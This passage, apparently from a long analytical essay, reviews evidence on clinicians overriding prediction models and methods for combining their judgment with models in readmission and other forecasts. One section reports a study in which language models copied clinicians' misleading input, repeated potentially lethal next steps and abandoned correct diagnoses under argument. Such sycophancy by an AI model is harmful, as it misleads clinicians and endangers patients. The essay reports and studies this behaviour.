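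Reviewers who could not see the pharmacists' judgments then looked for harm in the patients who received the drug. They found possible or definite harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Only 4 of the 56 harms were definite, and most of the serious ones were a lengthening of the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's rhythm. The pharmacists' criteria for judging an override also included the patient's QT interval before the drug. A patient whose interval was already long was probably more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to reach the threshold for harm, which could account for part of the sixfold difference.

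That comparison is between two kinds of override, so it can't show whether overriding an alert was worse than accepting it.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care prescribers accepted 40% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, and the other overrides put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The reviewers sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

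Reviewers in studies like these work mainly from the chart, so they are likely to miss undocumented information that could justify an override. If a doctor overrides an alert because of something the patient told her, and she doesn't write it down, the override may look like a mistake.

### Warning scores on the ward

Many hospitals use scores that warn staff when a patient may be getting worse. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, includes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. Few patients who stayed well triggered an alert, but sending the alerts to the nurse manager in real time did not change the share of flagged patients who moved to intensive care or the share who died. The review also describes a before-and-after study of pager alerts on two wards. Deaths fell and transfers to intensive care rose on the ward with older and sicker patients,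 but deaths did not fall on the other ward.

Studies like these test the score and the staff's response together. If patient outcomes don't improve, the staff may have dismissed correct alerts, already known which patients were in danger, or acted on the alerts without being able to help. A researcher would have to record each response to an alert and compare similar patients to tell these explanations apart.

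The sepsis evaluations in Michigan and Massachusetts measured how well the models predicted, and the readmission studies collected clinicians' estimates without showing them a score. So none of this evidence shows whether patients do better or worse when a clinician overrides a deterioration, sepsis or readmission score.

### CONCERN

CONCERN, the warning system built on nurses' charting, is designed to detect what a nurse already suspects and pass it on to the rest of the team, whereas such systems usually give a clinician a prediction to accept or override.

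Its developers start from an observation reported in CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*: "when nurses are concerned about a patient, they change how they measure the patient." A nurse who thinks that the woman with heart failure looks worse might check her blood pressure at 2 am, although the next check is not due until 6, and add a comment. The extra check is in the record, but a physician who looks only at the readings, which may all be normal, could miss it. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely view the concerns that nurses document, and electronic records have no equivalent of clipping a coloured note to the front of a paper chart.

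CONCERN uses machine learning to find the charting patterns that come before a patient gets worse, and language processing to analyze nurses' notes. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, and updates its risk score every hour. Because the score largely reflects the nurse's own worry, it should be more useful to a physician who hasn't spoken to her than to the nurse herself.

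Rossetti and colleagues published a randomised trial of the system in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, described a cluster-randomised design, which allocates whole groups, such as all the patients on a ward, instead of individuals. This suits a score that the whole team can see, since a physician could hardly use it for some patients and disregard it for others. The planned outcomes were death in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrest, unexpected transfer to intensive care and readmission within 30 days.

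AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, reports that the trial ran in two large health systems and found a 35.6% lower risk of death with CONCERN. Hospital stays were shorter by an average of more than half a day, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. If 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, the system would save about seven of them. That is a very large effect for a warning score, especially since accurate alerts changed nothing in an earlier trial. AMIA was celebrating its own members' work, so an independent trial in other hospitals would be valuable. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, was enthusiastic, provided the results hold up in ordinary practice. He also advised hospitals to expand intensive care capacity before adopting such a system, presumably because earlier warnings could send more patients there.

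The trial tested the whole package, so it can't separate the value of the nurses' private information from the effect of giving doctors any hourly score that makes them look at a patient again. A third group of wards with an equally prominent score, calculated from vital signs alone, would help separate the two. A fourth group, whose nurses could press a button marked "worried", would show whether the machine learning adds anything to asking nurses directly.

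The trial's overall result also doesn't show how well clinicians did when they disagreed with the score. Some patients with high scores may have needed no treatment, and the physicians who left them alone may have been right. Nurses may change how they chart once they know charting raises an alarm. A nurse who wants a doctor to come could take extra readings. This might improve the signal at first, but weaken it if other nurses did so routinely.

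### Adjusted forecasts, merchants and judges

Some fields outside medicine have better evidence on overrides, partly because the outcome is easier to observe or the employer could run an experiment.

Companies that forecast demand usually start with a statistical forecast, which staff then adjust. The adjustment has little effect on demand, so researchers can compare both forecasts with the same sales figure. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) did this for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers interpret as a sign of optimism.

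*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, describes the meetings at which staff adjusted the forecasts using information about promotions, customers, stock and the weather. The three manufacturers adjusted 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% to 14% of its weekly ones. A manufacturer seems unlikely to have had special information about nine products in ten. The paper also reviews laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept adjusting even when a display showed that the adjustments were costing them money. A likely explanation of the results at the four companies is that large adjustments more often came from knowledge of a particular event, such as a promotion,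 and small ones from a feeling that the number looked wrong.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from each store. Its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Because the buyers had made overrides for both sets of stores, the researchers could compare the results of following and ignoring them, which was not possible in the example of the 200 patients.

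Following the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it by more than 23% for new products whose sales were still growing. The losses outweighed the gains because most car parts are for older products. The researchers suggest that the buyers did well with new parts partly because the tool had no sales history to learn from. The buyers also talked to manufacturers, who see demand early because they supply the dealers that do warranty repairs. Interviews confirmed that such conversations were common, but the experiment didn't test whether they produced the gain. The buyers might have done better only because the tool performed so poorly on new products.

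Bail judges' decisions are harder to evaluate because of selective labels. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have missed a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city on the American east coast where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who releases 70 of every 100 defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 70 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who departs from the recommendations only because she is more lenient would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

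Some of those 70 low-risk defendants have no outcomes to measure because she detained them, so the researchers used other judges' decisions to estimate what was missing. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers looked at how the number of these defendants a judge releases relates to the number who then miss court or are rearrested, and used that relation to estimate the rate of missed court dates or rearrests for all of them. The conclusions depend on that extrapolation, but several other ways of making it gave similar results.

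On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. To look for private information, the researchers trained another algorithm to imitate each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The successful judges clearly outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so they must have used other useful information. The unsuccessful judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that whatever else they used was mostly noise. For example, after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent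 crime while on release, the unsuccessful judges detained more low-risk people without detectably improving results.

In a survey about when they set money bail, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the unsuccessful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

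Angelova and colleagues cite two contrasting studies of medical guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients responded to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

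### Which of these conditions hold at discharge

| Setting | Where overrides helped | Where they did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts | Large adjustments, and downward ones more often | Many small adjustments |
| Car parts | New products | Established and declining products |
| Bail | About 10% of judges | About 90% of judges |

The daughter's departure is like a promotion that a forecaster knows about but that isn't in the software's data. Both are specific facts with a fairly clear direction of effect. A physician who raises a risk from 14% to 17% because the patient "seems frail" is probably closer to the forecasters who made small corrections. But a hospital couldn't separate good overrides from bad by size alone, because the physician departed as far from the model for the man with failing kidneys, about whom he knew nothing new, as for the patient whose daughter was leaving.

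A model has usually been trained on thousands of discharges similar to the one it is assessing. It predicts less well when something has changed since its data ended. If the local home care agency closed last week, the discharge nurse knows that every patient who depends on it is at greater risk, but the model's predictions will not reflect this until the hospital retrains it.

It is less clear whether clinicians tend to overestimate or underestimate risk. The forecasters tended to be too optimistic, and a hospital short of beds might expect its physicians to underestimate the risk of sending patients home. Nguyen and colleagues also suspected optimism, but the attending physicians in Miller and colleagues' survey gave estimates well above the recorded readmission rate. A hospital would need its own data to know whether to be more suspicious of overrides that raise a risk estimate or those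 that lower it.

The bail result raises the possibility that a few physicians override well and most don't, in which case a hospital should trust some more than others. Identifying the few who override well would be difficult. If a physician overrides the model for 100 patients a year and 20% of them return, chance alone gives his return rate a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4 points by which the average judge fell short of the algorithm. Reducing the standard error to 1.2 points would take about 1,100 overrides. Sending admissions to whichever team is on duty comes close to the random assignment in the bail study, but team members make decisions together, so it would be unclear whose skill the result measured.

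Judges also have a single legal objective, to avoid missed court dates and new crimes. A physician deciding about discharge also has to consider what the patient wants, whether another night in hospital could harm her and who else needs the bed, so an override that increases readmissions could still be right.

### Trials in which clinicians keep using the model

A hospital could borrow the car-parts design without withholding care that a physician thinks essential. Suppose it has 50 nurse visits a week. The physicians and the model each select 50 patients, and the 30 patients on both lists get a visit. Each week a coin toss decides whether the other 20 visits go to the remaining patients on the physicians' list or on the model's. After many weeks, the hospital can compare readmissions between the two kinds of weeks, counting all the patients on either list. It makes 50 visits every week,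 so the result doesn't depend on who would visit more people.

This design would be vulnerable to a problem that Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. People's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm, and may stay changed when they decide a case without it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 took this into account. They distinguish four effects, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose four groups of physicians make discharge decisions in the sixth month of a trial.

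| Physicians' access to the model | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time this month | 76 |
| Since the first month | 72 |
| For five months, but not this month | 66 |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the model for the first time, here 6 decisions per 100. The habituation effect is the difference between long-standing and first-time users, here a loss of 4. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 2, which is what a hospital gets if it adopts the model permanently. The skilling effect compares physicians who have just lost the model with those who never had it. Here it is also a loss of 4, as might happen if physicians stopped asking patients about their families because the score seemed to cover everything.

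Researchers who measured only the global effect would find a gain of 2 and might conclude that the model has little to offer. The larger immediate effect suggests that the model helps a good deal at first and that physicians then use it less well, perhaps because they have stopped reading its predictions or begun to accept them without thinking. The hospital could try to fix either problem.

Randomising patients, the most obvious design, can give a more misleading answer. Each physician sees the model for about half of his patients and makes decisions about the others after becoming used to it. In the invented figures, if partial exposure changed physicians as much as full exposure did, the trial would compare 72 with 66 and show a gain of 6, three times the real one. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising individual decisions gives biased estimates whether people come to over-rely on an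 algorithm, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. The coin toss for nurse visits has the same weakness, and physicians who learn that their choices count only in some weeks may make them less carefully.

Randomising physicians instead gives a good estimate of the global effect but not of the other three. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some physicians always have the model, some never do, and some gain access while others lose it, at staggered dates. The trial therefore contains all four groups in the table at any time. This design gives less precise estimates from the same number of physicians because it divides them into more groups.

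Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that one physician's access doesn't affect another's decisions. On a hospital ward, physicians hand patients over to each other at the end of a shift, and a physician who has seen a score may mention it to one who hasn't. A hospital could randomise whole wards, as in a cluster-randomised trial, but a hospital with 12 wards would then have only 12 units to divide among the groups.

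## Methods for building clinical judgment into a prediction

When a physician sees a model's estimate and changes it as he likes, the hospital is relying on him to combine his judgment with the model's, which people tend to do badly. The hospital can instead decide in advance what to ask him and how to use his answer. In demand planning, the choice of method affects accuracy. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared four established methods: letting planners adjust the forecast, statistically correcting the planners' own forecasts, averaging the two forecasts, and using the planners' judgment as a model input. A newer method, which trains the model by repeatedly reweighting human judgment against model predictions, was more accurate than all four.

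The table lists the main options for a hospital that wants to predict readmission.

| Method | What the clinician provides | What the system does with it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in a formula | Several small judgments, such as frailty from 1 to 5 | Adds them up with fixed weights | Ratings and outcomes for a few hundred patients |
| Adjustment | A change to the model's estimate for facts it doesn't use | Applies the change, scaled by how past changes turned out | Past adjustments and outcomes |
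| Estimate as a variable | His own risk estimate | Refits the whole model with the estimate included | An estimate for every patient in the training data |
| Deferral | A full decision, for some patients | Uses either his decision or the model's | His decisions and the outcomes for all kinds of patients |
| Exchange | An estimate, revised several times | Revises the model's estimate in reply | A long run of exchanges with outcomes |
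| Free text | Whatever he writes | Gives it to a language model with the record | Test cases, to see how the text changes the output |

### Ratings that a formula combines

In the oldest method, the clinician makes several small judgments and a formula combines them. For the woman with heart failure, the physician might rate from 1 to 5 how frail she looks, how well she understands her medicines, and how much help she will have at home. The hospital collects the same ratings for other patients, records who is readmitted within 30 days, and fits a weight for each rating and for the model's score. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten readmissions per weight, so these four weights would require about 200 patients if 20% are readmitted.

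A 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, as summarized on CogSci Summaries, gives an early medical example. Pathologists rated patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, on nine dimensions. Equations fitted to these ratings and survival times then predicted survival better than the pathologists did. The ratings contained useful information about survival that the pathologists did not use in their own predictions.

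Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, defend this division of labour more generally. Building on a neglected part of Meehl's book, they argue that clinicians provide information that frequency tables can't capture or outperform, but that a mechanical rule should still make the final decision. In one of their two studies, models based only on clinical speculation performed well compared with statistical regression models. In the other, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments, made without their input. If clinical speculation can do nearly as well as a fitted model, a hospital with no data of its own might reasonably start with its clinicians' ideas about what matters and replace them with fitted weights later.

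The form limits what the clinician can contribute. The daughter's move fits under "help at home", but the form has no place for a fact that nobody foresaw. The hospital could add a rating for "anything else that worries you". Its weight would reflect the average predictive value of everything clinicians had put there in the past, which would be much too low for a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. For such facts, the physician still needs a way to override the formula.

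### Asking for an adjustment

A physician's overall estimate mixes a reading of the chart with whatever the physician knows beyond it. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking only for the second part, which Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call the private information adjustment. Physicians would estimate how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information they have that the algorithm doesn't use.

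If people make random errors, asking clinicians only how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction provably leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a whole forecast, even when the algorithm uses the whole forecast only as an input. Suppose a nurse knows facts about her patients that aren't in the record and that typically change the length of stay by one day in either direction. Her random errors are typically one day in judging the recorded facts and half a day in judging her own. If she forecasts the whole stay, a fitted model can subtract what the record predicts, but what remains still contains both errors and accounts for only 44% of the variation that her private facts cause. If she gives only the adjustment, her error in judging the recorded facts doesn't affect it, and the adjustment accounts for 80% of that variation.

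The advantage of asking for the adjustment shrinks when her errors come from other sources. If her judgment of her own facts were off by two days, the whole forecast would account for 17% of the variation and the adjustment for 20%. If she made no random errors, asking for either would work equally well. Ibrahim and colleagues' controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. They did not test clinicians, who may be more consistent at reading charts than students are at an unfamiliar forecasting task. However, the studies of clinicians and formulas suggest that clinicians are still considerably inconsistent.

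Clinicians who adjust a model's estimate need to be told which inputs it uses. Otherwise, a physician might adjust a patient's estimate for his failing kidneys even though the model already accounts for them.

The scale for adjustments also needs care. Raising the risk estimate for the woman with heart failure from 14% to 30% multiplies her odds by about 2.6. The same increase of 16 percentage points would multiply the odds by almost 11 for a patient at 2%, and by less than 2 for a patient at 45%. A form could offer choices such as "half as likely again", "twice as likely" and "three times as likely", and the software could convert them to odds. If records later show that patients whose odds physicians doubled had odds only 1.5 times the model's estimate, the system can shrink future adjustments accordingly.

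### The centaur model

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, add the clinician's estimate to the model's variables and refit the whole model. They call the result a centaur, after a style of chess in which people and computers play as one team. A weighted average of two finished estimates only adjusts the weight on each, while refitting can also change the weights on the patient's age, test results and other variables. Since the refitted model could reproduce the weighted average, it can't fit the same data worse, and Dean and colleagues prove this for squared error. It may still do worse on new patients if the extra flexibility makes it fit noise.

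Dean and colleagues say this lets the influence of the clinician's estimate vary with its value. In the equations they analyse, however, the estimate has the same weight for all patients, as in constant weighting. A model built from decision trees can vary the weight, but only according to what is in the record. Two patients with identical records and estimates would get the same prediction, even if the physician had new information about one and only a hunch about the other.

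Researchers tested the method on 1,537 patients who had a kidney, liver or heart transplant at Mayo Clinic Arizona between 2015 and 2018. Of these, 23% were readmitted within 30 days. The best of several machine-learning models used the patients' age, blood glucose, length of stay, donor details and other recorded facts. The researchers then surveyed 38 doctors and advanced practice providers, who made 125 risk estimates for 83 of the patients.

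| Model | C-statistic | Correct yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula imitating the experts | 0.57 | 75.6% |
| Machine learning alone | 0.84 | 86.8% |
| Centaur | 0.86 | 88.1% |

Dean and colleagues conclude that the experts contributed "unique and complementary information", although they predicted badly on their own. (Predicting that no patient would return would have been right for 77% of patients, more than the formula imitating the experts got right.) That conclusion doesn't hold if "information" means facts about patients, because the model could not use the experts' private information.

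To make the comparison fair, the survey showed the experts exactly the variables that the machine-learning model used. The experts had not met the patients for the study, and nobody told them whether a patient had help at home. Their estimates could therefore reflect their medical knowledge, but no information about a particular patient that the model lacked.

The researchers then replaced the experts' individual answers with the output of a linear formula fitted to the survey answers, because they needed an estimate for all 1,537 patients and had estimates for only 83. The formula has six variables: age, body mass index, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), average blood glucose on the last day, HbA1c (a measure of long-term glucose) and a history of diabetes. For a 60-year-old diabetic with a body mass index of 30, a creatinine of 1.5, an average glucose of 160 and an HbA1c of 7%,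 it gives 31%. Its output depends only on these variables, all of which are in the patient's record and were already in the machine-learning model.

The paper's theory supports this. According to one theorem, the gain from adding the expert's estimate depends on how much of that estimate a model of the same form could not reproduce from the recorded variables. If the estimate is a linear formula of six recorded variables, a baseline that can add up those variables could reproduce all of it, and the gain would be zero.

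The C-statistic may have risen by 2.4 points because the machine-learning model was given a ready-made sum. The model consists of decision trees, which divide patients by one variable at a time. Approximating a weighted sum of six variables takes many such divisions, and a model with just over 1,100 training patients can't learn them all reliably. With the sum supplied, it can divide patients by the total in one step. The experts may have given a useful hint about which variables belong together, but the hospital needs to collect that only once. Chance may also have contributed. Each test set had about 384 patients, of whom some 88 returned, so a single C-statistic of 0.84 has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Comparing two models on the same patients is less noisy, and the researchers repeated the split five times. They could distinguish between these explanations by giving the trees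 a sum of the same six variables with weights set without clinicians' input.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out tacit knowledge, which is what clinicians know that isn't in the structured variables. The experts named some of what was missing, including patients' social circumstances and whether they take their medicines. Asked what they would do for a patient likely to return, the transplant physicians stressed support from a caregiver at home, particularly for elderly patients.

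A centaur model that uses clinicians' private information would need an estimate from someone who had met the patient, both for every patient in the training data and for every patient it is later used on. The Dallas regression was a minimal version, with only the model's score and the clinician's rating as variables. Refitting a model with dozens of variables to include such ratings would take several thousand ratings, and 125 estimates made from the charts of 83 patients can't substitute for them.

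### Deferral

Deferral gives each patient to either the model or the clinician. A simple rule sends the clinician every case in which the model is unsure, but he may be unsure about those patients too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018 that developers should train the model with the person's own accuracy in view, an approach known as learning to defer. The training minimises the total of

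(1 − *r*) × model's error + *r* × (clinician's error + *c*)

over all past patients. Here *r* is 1 if the rule sends the patient to the clinician and 0 if it does not, and *c* is the cost of his time. The two parts are fitted together, so the model's errors on patients it will never handle don't count, and it can specialise in the rest.

For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are unusual in a way that appears in the record, such as having a rare disease.

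| Who decides | Errors on 80 ordinary patients | Errors on 20 unusual patients | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Ordinary model alone | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Ordinary model, with unusual patients sent to the clinician | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Model trained to defer, with unusual patients sent to the clinician | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The specialised model might make 9 errors on the unusual patients if it had to handle them, making it worse overall than the ordinary model. A hospital that compared the models' accuracy on all 100 patients would therefore wrongly choose the ordinary model.

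An algorithm can't minimise this total directly through small adjustments, because *r* jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing gradually. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag addressed this by treating "defer" as a third possible answer, alongside "will return" and "won't return". Training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer, and also on "defer" when the clinician was right. This requires the clinician's decisions on past patients of every kind, including those the rule would later leave to the algorithm.

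A deferral rule assigns each patient to either the physician or the model, which saves time but discards the other's evidence. In the earlier example, the physician and the model each put a patient's risk at 40%, the base rate is 20%, and their evidence is independent. The best estimate is 64%, but a deferral rule gives 40% whichever one it chooses. If the rule assigns the woman with heart failure to the model, the prediction leaves out the news about her daughter. If it assigns her to the physician, the prediction can include that news, but he weighs her chart by eye, less consistently than the model would.

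The rule also has to choose from the record, before anyone has asked the physician what he knows. It treats patients with identical records the same way, so it can learn that physicians do well with a rare disease but not that this physician got a phone call about a patient this morning. Deferral therefore suits tasks in which the clinician's advantage depends on recorded features of the case, and is poorly suited to using private information. The rule would lose less information if it could also choose to combine both estimates, as in the simulated division of work between radiologists and an AI, or if the physician could reclaim any patient about whom he knows something new. The method of Alur and colleagues for indistinguishable patients is also selective, but it keeps both sources by including the physician's judgment in the prediction where it helps.

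### Exchanging estimates until they agree

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol in which a physician and a model reach agreement by exchanging numerical estimates. The model gives an estimate, the physician replies with their own, the model revises, and so on until the two estimates are within a chosen distance of each other. The motivating example is a doctor whose observations are hard to record, and the protocol doesn't require either side to describe the evidence behind its estimate.

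For the woman with heart failure, with an agreed distance of five percentage points, the exchange might go as follows.

1. The model's estimate is 14%.
2. The physician, who knows about the daughter, replies with 30%.
3. The system looks up earlier patients for whom the model had started at 14% and the physician had replied with 30%. About 30% of them returned, so these replies deserve to be taken seriously. But among those with blood results as good as hers, only 24% did. The model's new estimate is 24%.
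4. The physician infers that something in the chart is more reassuring than he had thought, and replies with 26%. The gap is two points, and the exchange ends.

The guarantee requires both sides to meet a condition called conversation calibration. Among patients for whom the physician replies with 30% to an estimate of 14%, for example, about 30% must return, and the same must hold for every other pair of estimates, in every round and for both sides. Because 30% is then the right average for those patients, replacing 14% with 30% lowers their average squared error by 0.16², or about 0.026. Every reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε likewise lowers the average squared error by more than ε². Squared error can't fall below zero, so disagreements larger than ε must eventually stop.

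Over a long enough series of patients, the physician's and algorithm's estimates provably come within ε of each other for all but a share δ of patients, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Where they agree, their final estimates have a lower squared error than either party's starting estimates, and longer conversations bring larger gains. For agreement within 10 percentage points on 90% of patients, the limit is 1,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and real exchanges might end after three or four, but the guaranteed limit is too high to be practical on a ward. In a second version, the two exchange recommended actions, such as "discharge" or "keep another day", so the physician doesn't have to give probabilities. This lowers the limit to 1/(εδ), where ε is now measured in the value of the decision to the physician.

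Developers can use an efficient algorithm to make any existing model meet its side of the condition, whoever replies to it, but nobody can do the same for the physician. The radiologists who saw an AI's predictions violated the condition because they raised their own estimates when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, although they should on average have lowered them. The attending physicians in the survey by Miller and colleagues would probably have violated it too, because their estimates averaged 35% while 22% of patients had a recorded return.

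Even two perfect reasoners can agree without pooling what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, in which each party holds one random binary digit and the outcome depends on whether the digits match. A medical equivalent might be a drug that works only if the dose suits how fast the patient breaks it down. Suppose the physician knows that the patient takes the high dose, and the record shows that the patient breaks the drug down slowly. If the drug works for half the patients on each dose and half the patients at each speed, neither fact alone changes the odds. Both parties start at 50%, agree at once and stop, although the two facts together would have settled the question.

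Collina and colleagues also give a requirement that rules this out. Whenever a model using both sets of facts would beat a constant guess, some model using only one set must also beat it, if only slightly. The dose example doesn't meet this requirement. If the requirement holds and both parties meet a stronger version of the calibration condition, their conversation produces predictions at least as accurate as those of the best of a class of models fitted to the pooled facts. Readmission probably meets the requirement more often than not, since losing a caregiver raises the risk of most patients whatever else is in the record. A physician who suspects that a fact matters only in combination with something in the chart should state the fact.

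### Free text and language models

A physician can give a language model a fact or an opinion in ordinary words, without a form or scale. The hospital doesn't need to fit any weights, but it also can't control how much the physician's words influence the output. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' reasoning affects the output. The study used 61 diagnostic puzzles from the case records of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ran each one 20 times through 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

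Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions. In the first, it received only the case description. In the second, it also received an expert's diagnoses, including the correct one, and the expert's next steps. In the third, it received misleading input, which was the expert's list with the correct diagnosis removed and the next steps replaced by poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

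Expert input raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the gain was significant for all 21 versions. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. The loss was significant for 14 versions and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points. The average gain and loss aren't comparable, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could improve by copying it. Lopez and colleagues say that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The models plainly copied a good deal, since the share of runs in which at least three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the output rose from 66% to 94%.

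Clinicians had rated the misleading next steps by the harm they could do. Of the steps that could cause a patient's death, a model repeated an average of 32% in at least one of its 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%, but also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions.

In another experiment, a simulated clinician argued with a model about its diagnosis. Ideally, the model would change a wrong diagnosis and keep a correct one.

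| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis when wrong | Switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with almost any argument, so its agreement was not evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning mode on resisted bad arguments but also good ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, so a hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model.

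The overlap problem takes a new form with language models. If a physician tells a model that he suspects a clot and it then lists a clot first, the list mostly repeats his own opinion. This is harder to notice than the rise in a risk score after extra test orders, because the list looks like an independent analysis.

Lopez and colleagues gave the models opinions but no new observations about the patient, because they kept only cases that a reader could diagnose from the description alone. Their study therefore did not test whether language models make good use of a new observation, such as "her daughter sorts her pills and is moving away on Friday". The results do suggest that physicians should type the observation and leave out their conclusion, so that the model can weigh the fact without an answer to copy.

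A clinician who shares a conclusion with the model should also say how sure he is. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, opening the clinician's input with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input, while the models kept their gains from expert input. The models also repeated mildly and moderately harmful steps much less often. The statement made much less difference for steps that could cause death, and GPT-5 did not reliably improve on these. Such a warning is easy to add, but it depends on clinicians doubting themselves at the right moments, and misled clinicians often feel sure.

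### Asking before showing the model's output

Most of these methods need an estimate from the clinician that the model has not influenced. In the transplant survey, the experts saw the model's prediction after giving their own, and on average moved 36% of the way towards it. At that rate, a physician who would have estimated 30% for a patient the model puts at 14% would give about 24% after seeing the prediction. A formula that combined that 24% with the model's 14% would count the model's evidence twice and give the physician's estimate the wrong weight. Asking him first also records his own estimate, which can be checked later to see whether he had information the model lacked.

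For models that easily change their answers to match a clinician's, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" routine, in which the clinician gets the model's diagnoses before entering his own reasoning. This is compatible with having clinicians give their judgment first if the software records both views before revealing either. The software can also ask physicians for an adjustment to the prediction before showing it, because they need to know which facts the model uses but not the number it has produced.

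### Workload

Asking clinicians questions takes time, and so does resolving disagreements. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert, and that experts spend considerable time reconciling the contradiction. Having two radiologists read every image improves accuracy, but its cost has kept it from spreading widely in the United States.

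One method is to build a system that gives advice only when the advice is likely to be worth the interruption. The expert decides first. The system then estimates how likely the expert is to be wrong, how likely they are to accept a contradiction given their confidence and the model's, and whether the expected improvement justifies the time they would spend on the advice. A less accurate model can give better advice if it does well on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. In simulations that combined real data with models of how people take advice, these systems added more value than conventional ones and avoided making experts' decisions worse. The method needs records of each expert's decisions, confidence and past responses to advice, which few hospitals keep.

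A hospital could use similar reasoning to decide which patients to ask physicians about. Suppose it sends a nurse to every patient above a 20% risk. For a patient at 14%, a fact that multiplies her odds by a little over 1.5 would change the decision, so it is worth asking the physician whether he knows of one. For a patient at 3%, a fact would have to multiply the odds by eight. Asking only about patients between about 8% and 40% would catch facts that change the decision by multiplying or dividing the odds by up to three. It would miss the rare decisive fact about a patient at 3%, so the form should also let physicians volunteer such facts unasked.

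### Refitting as clinicians change

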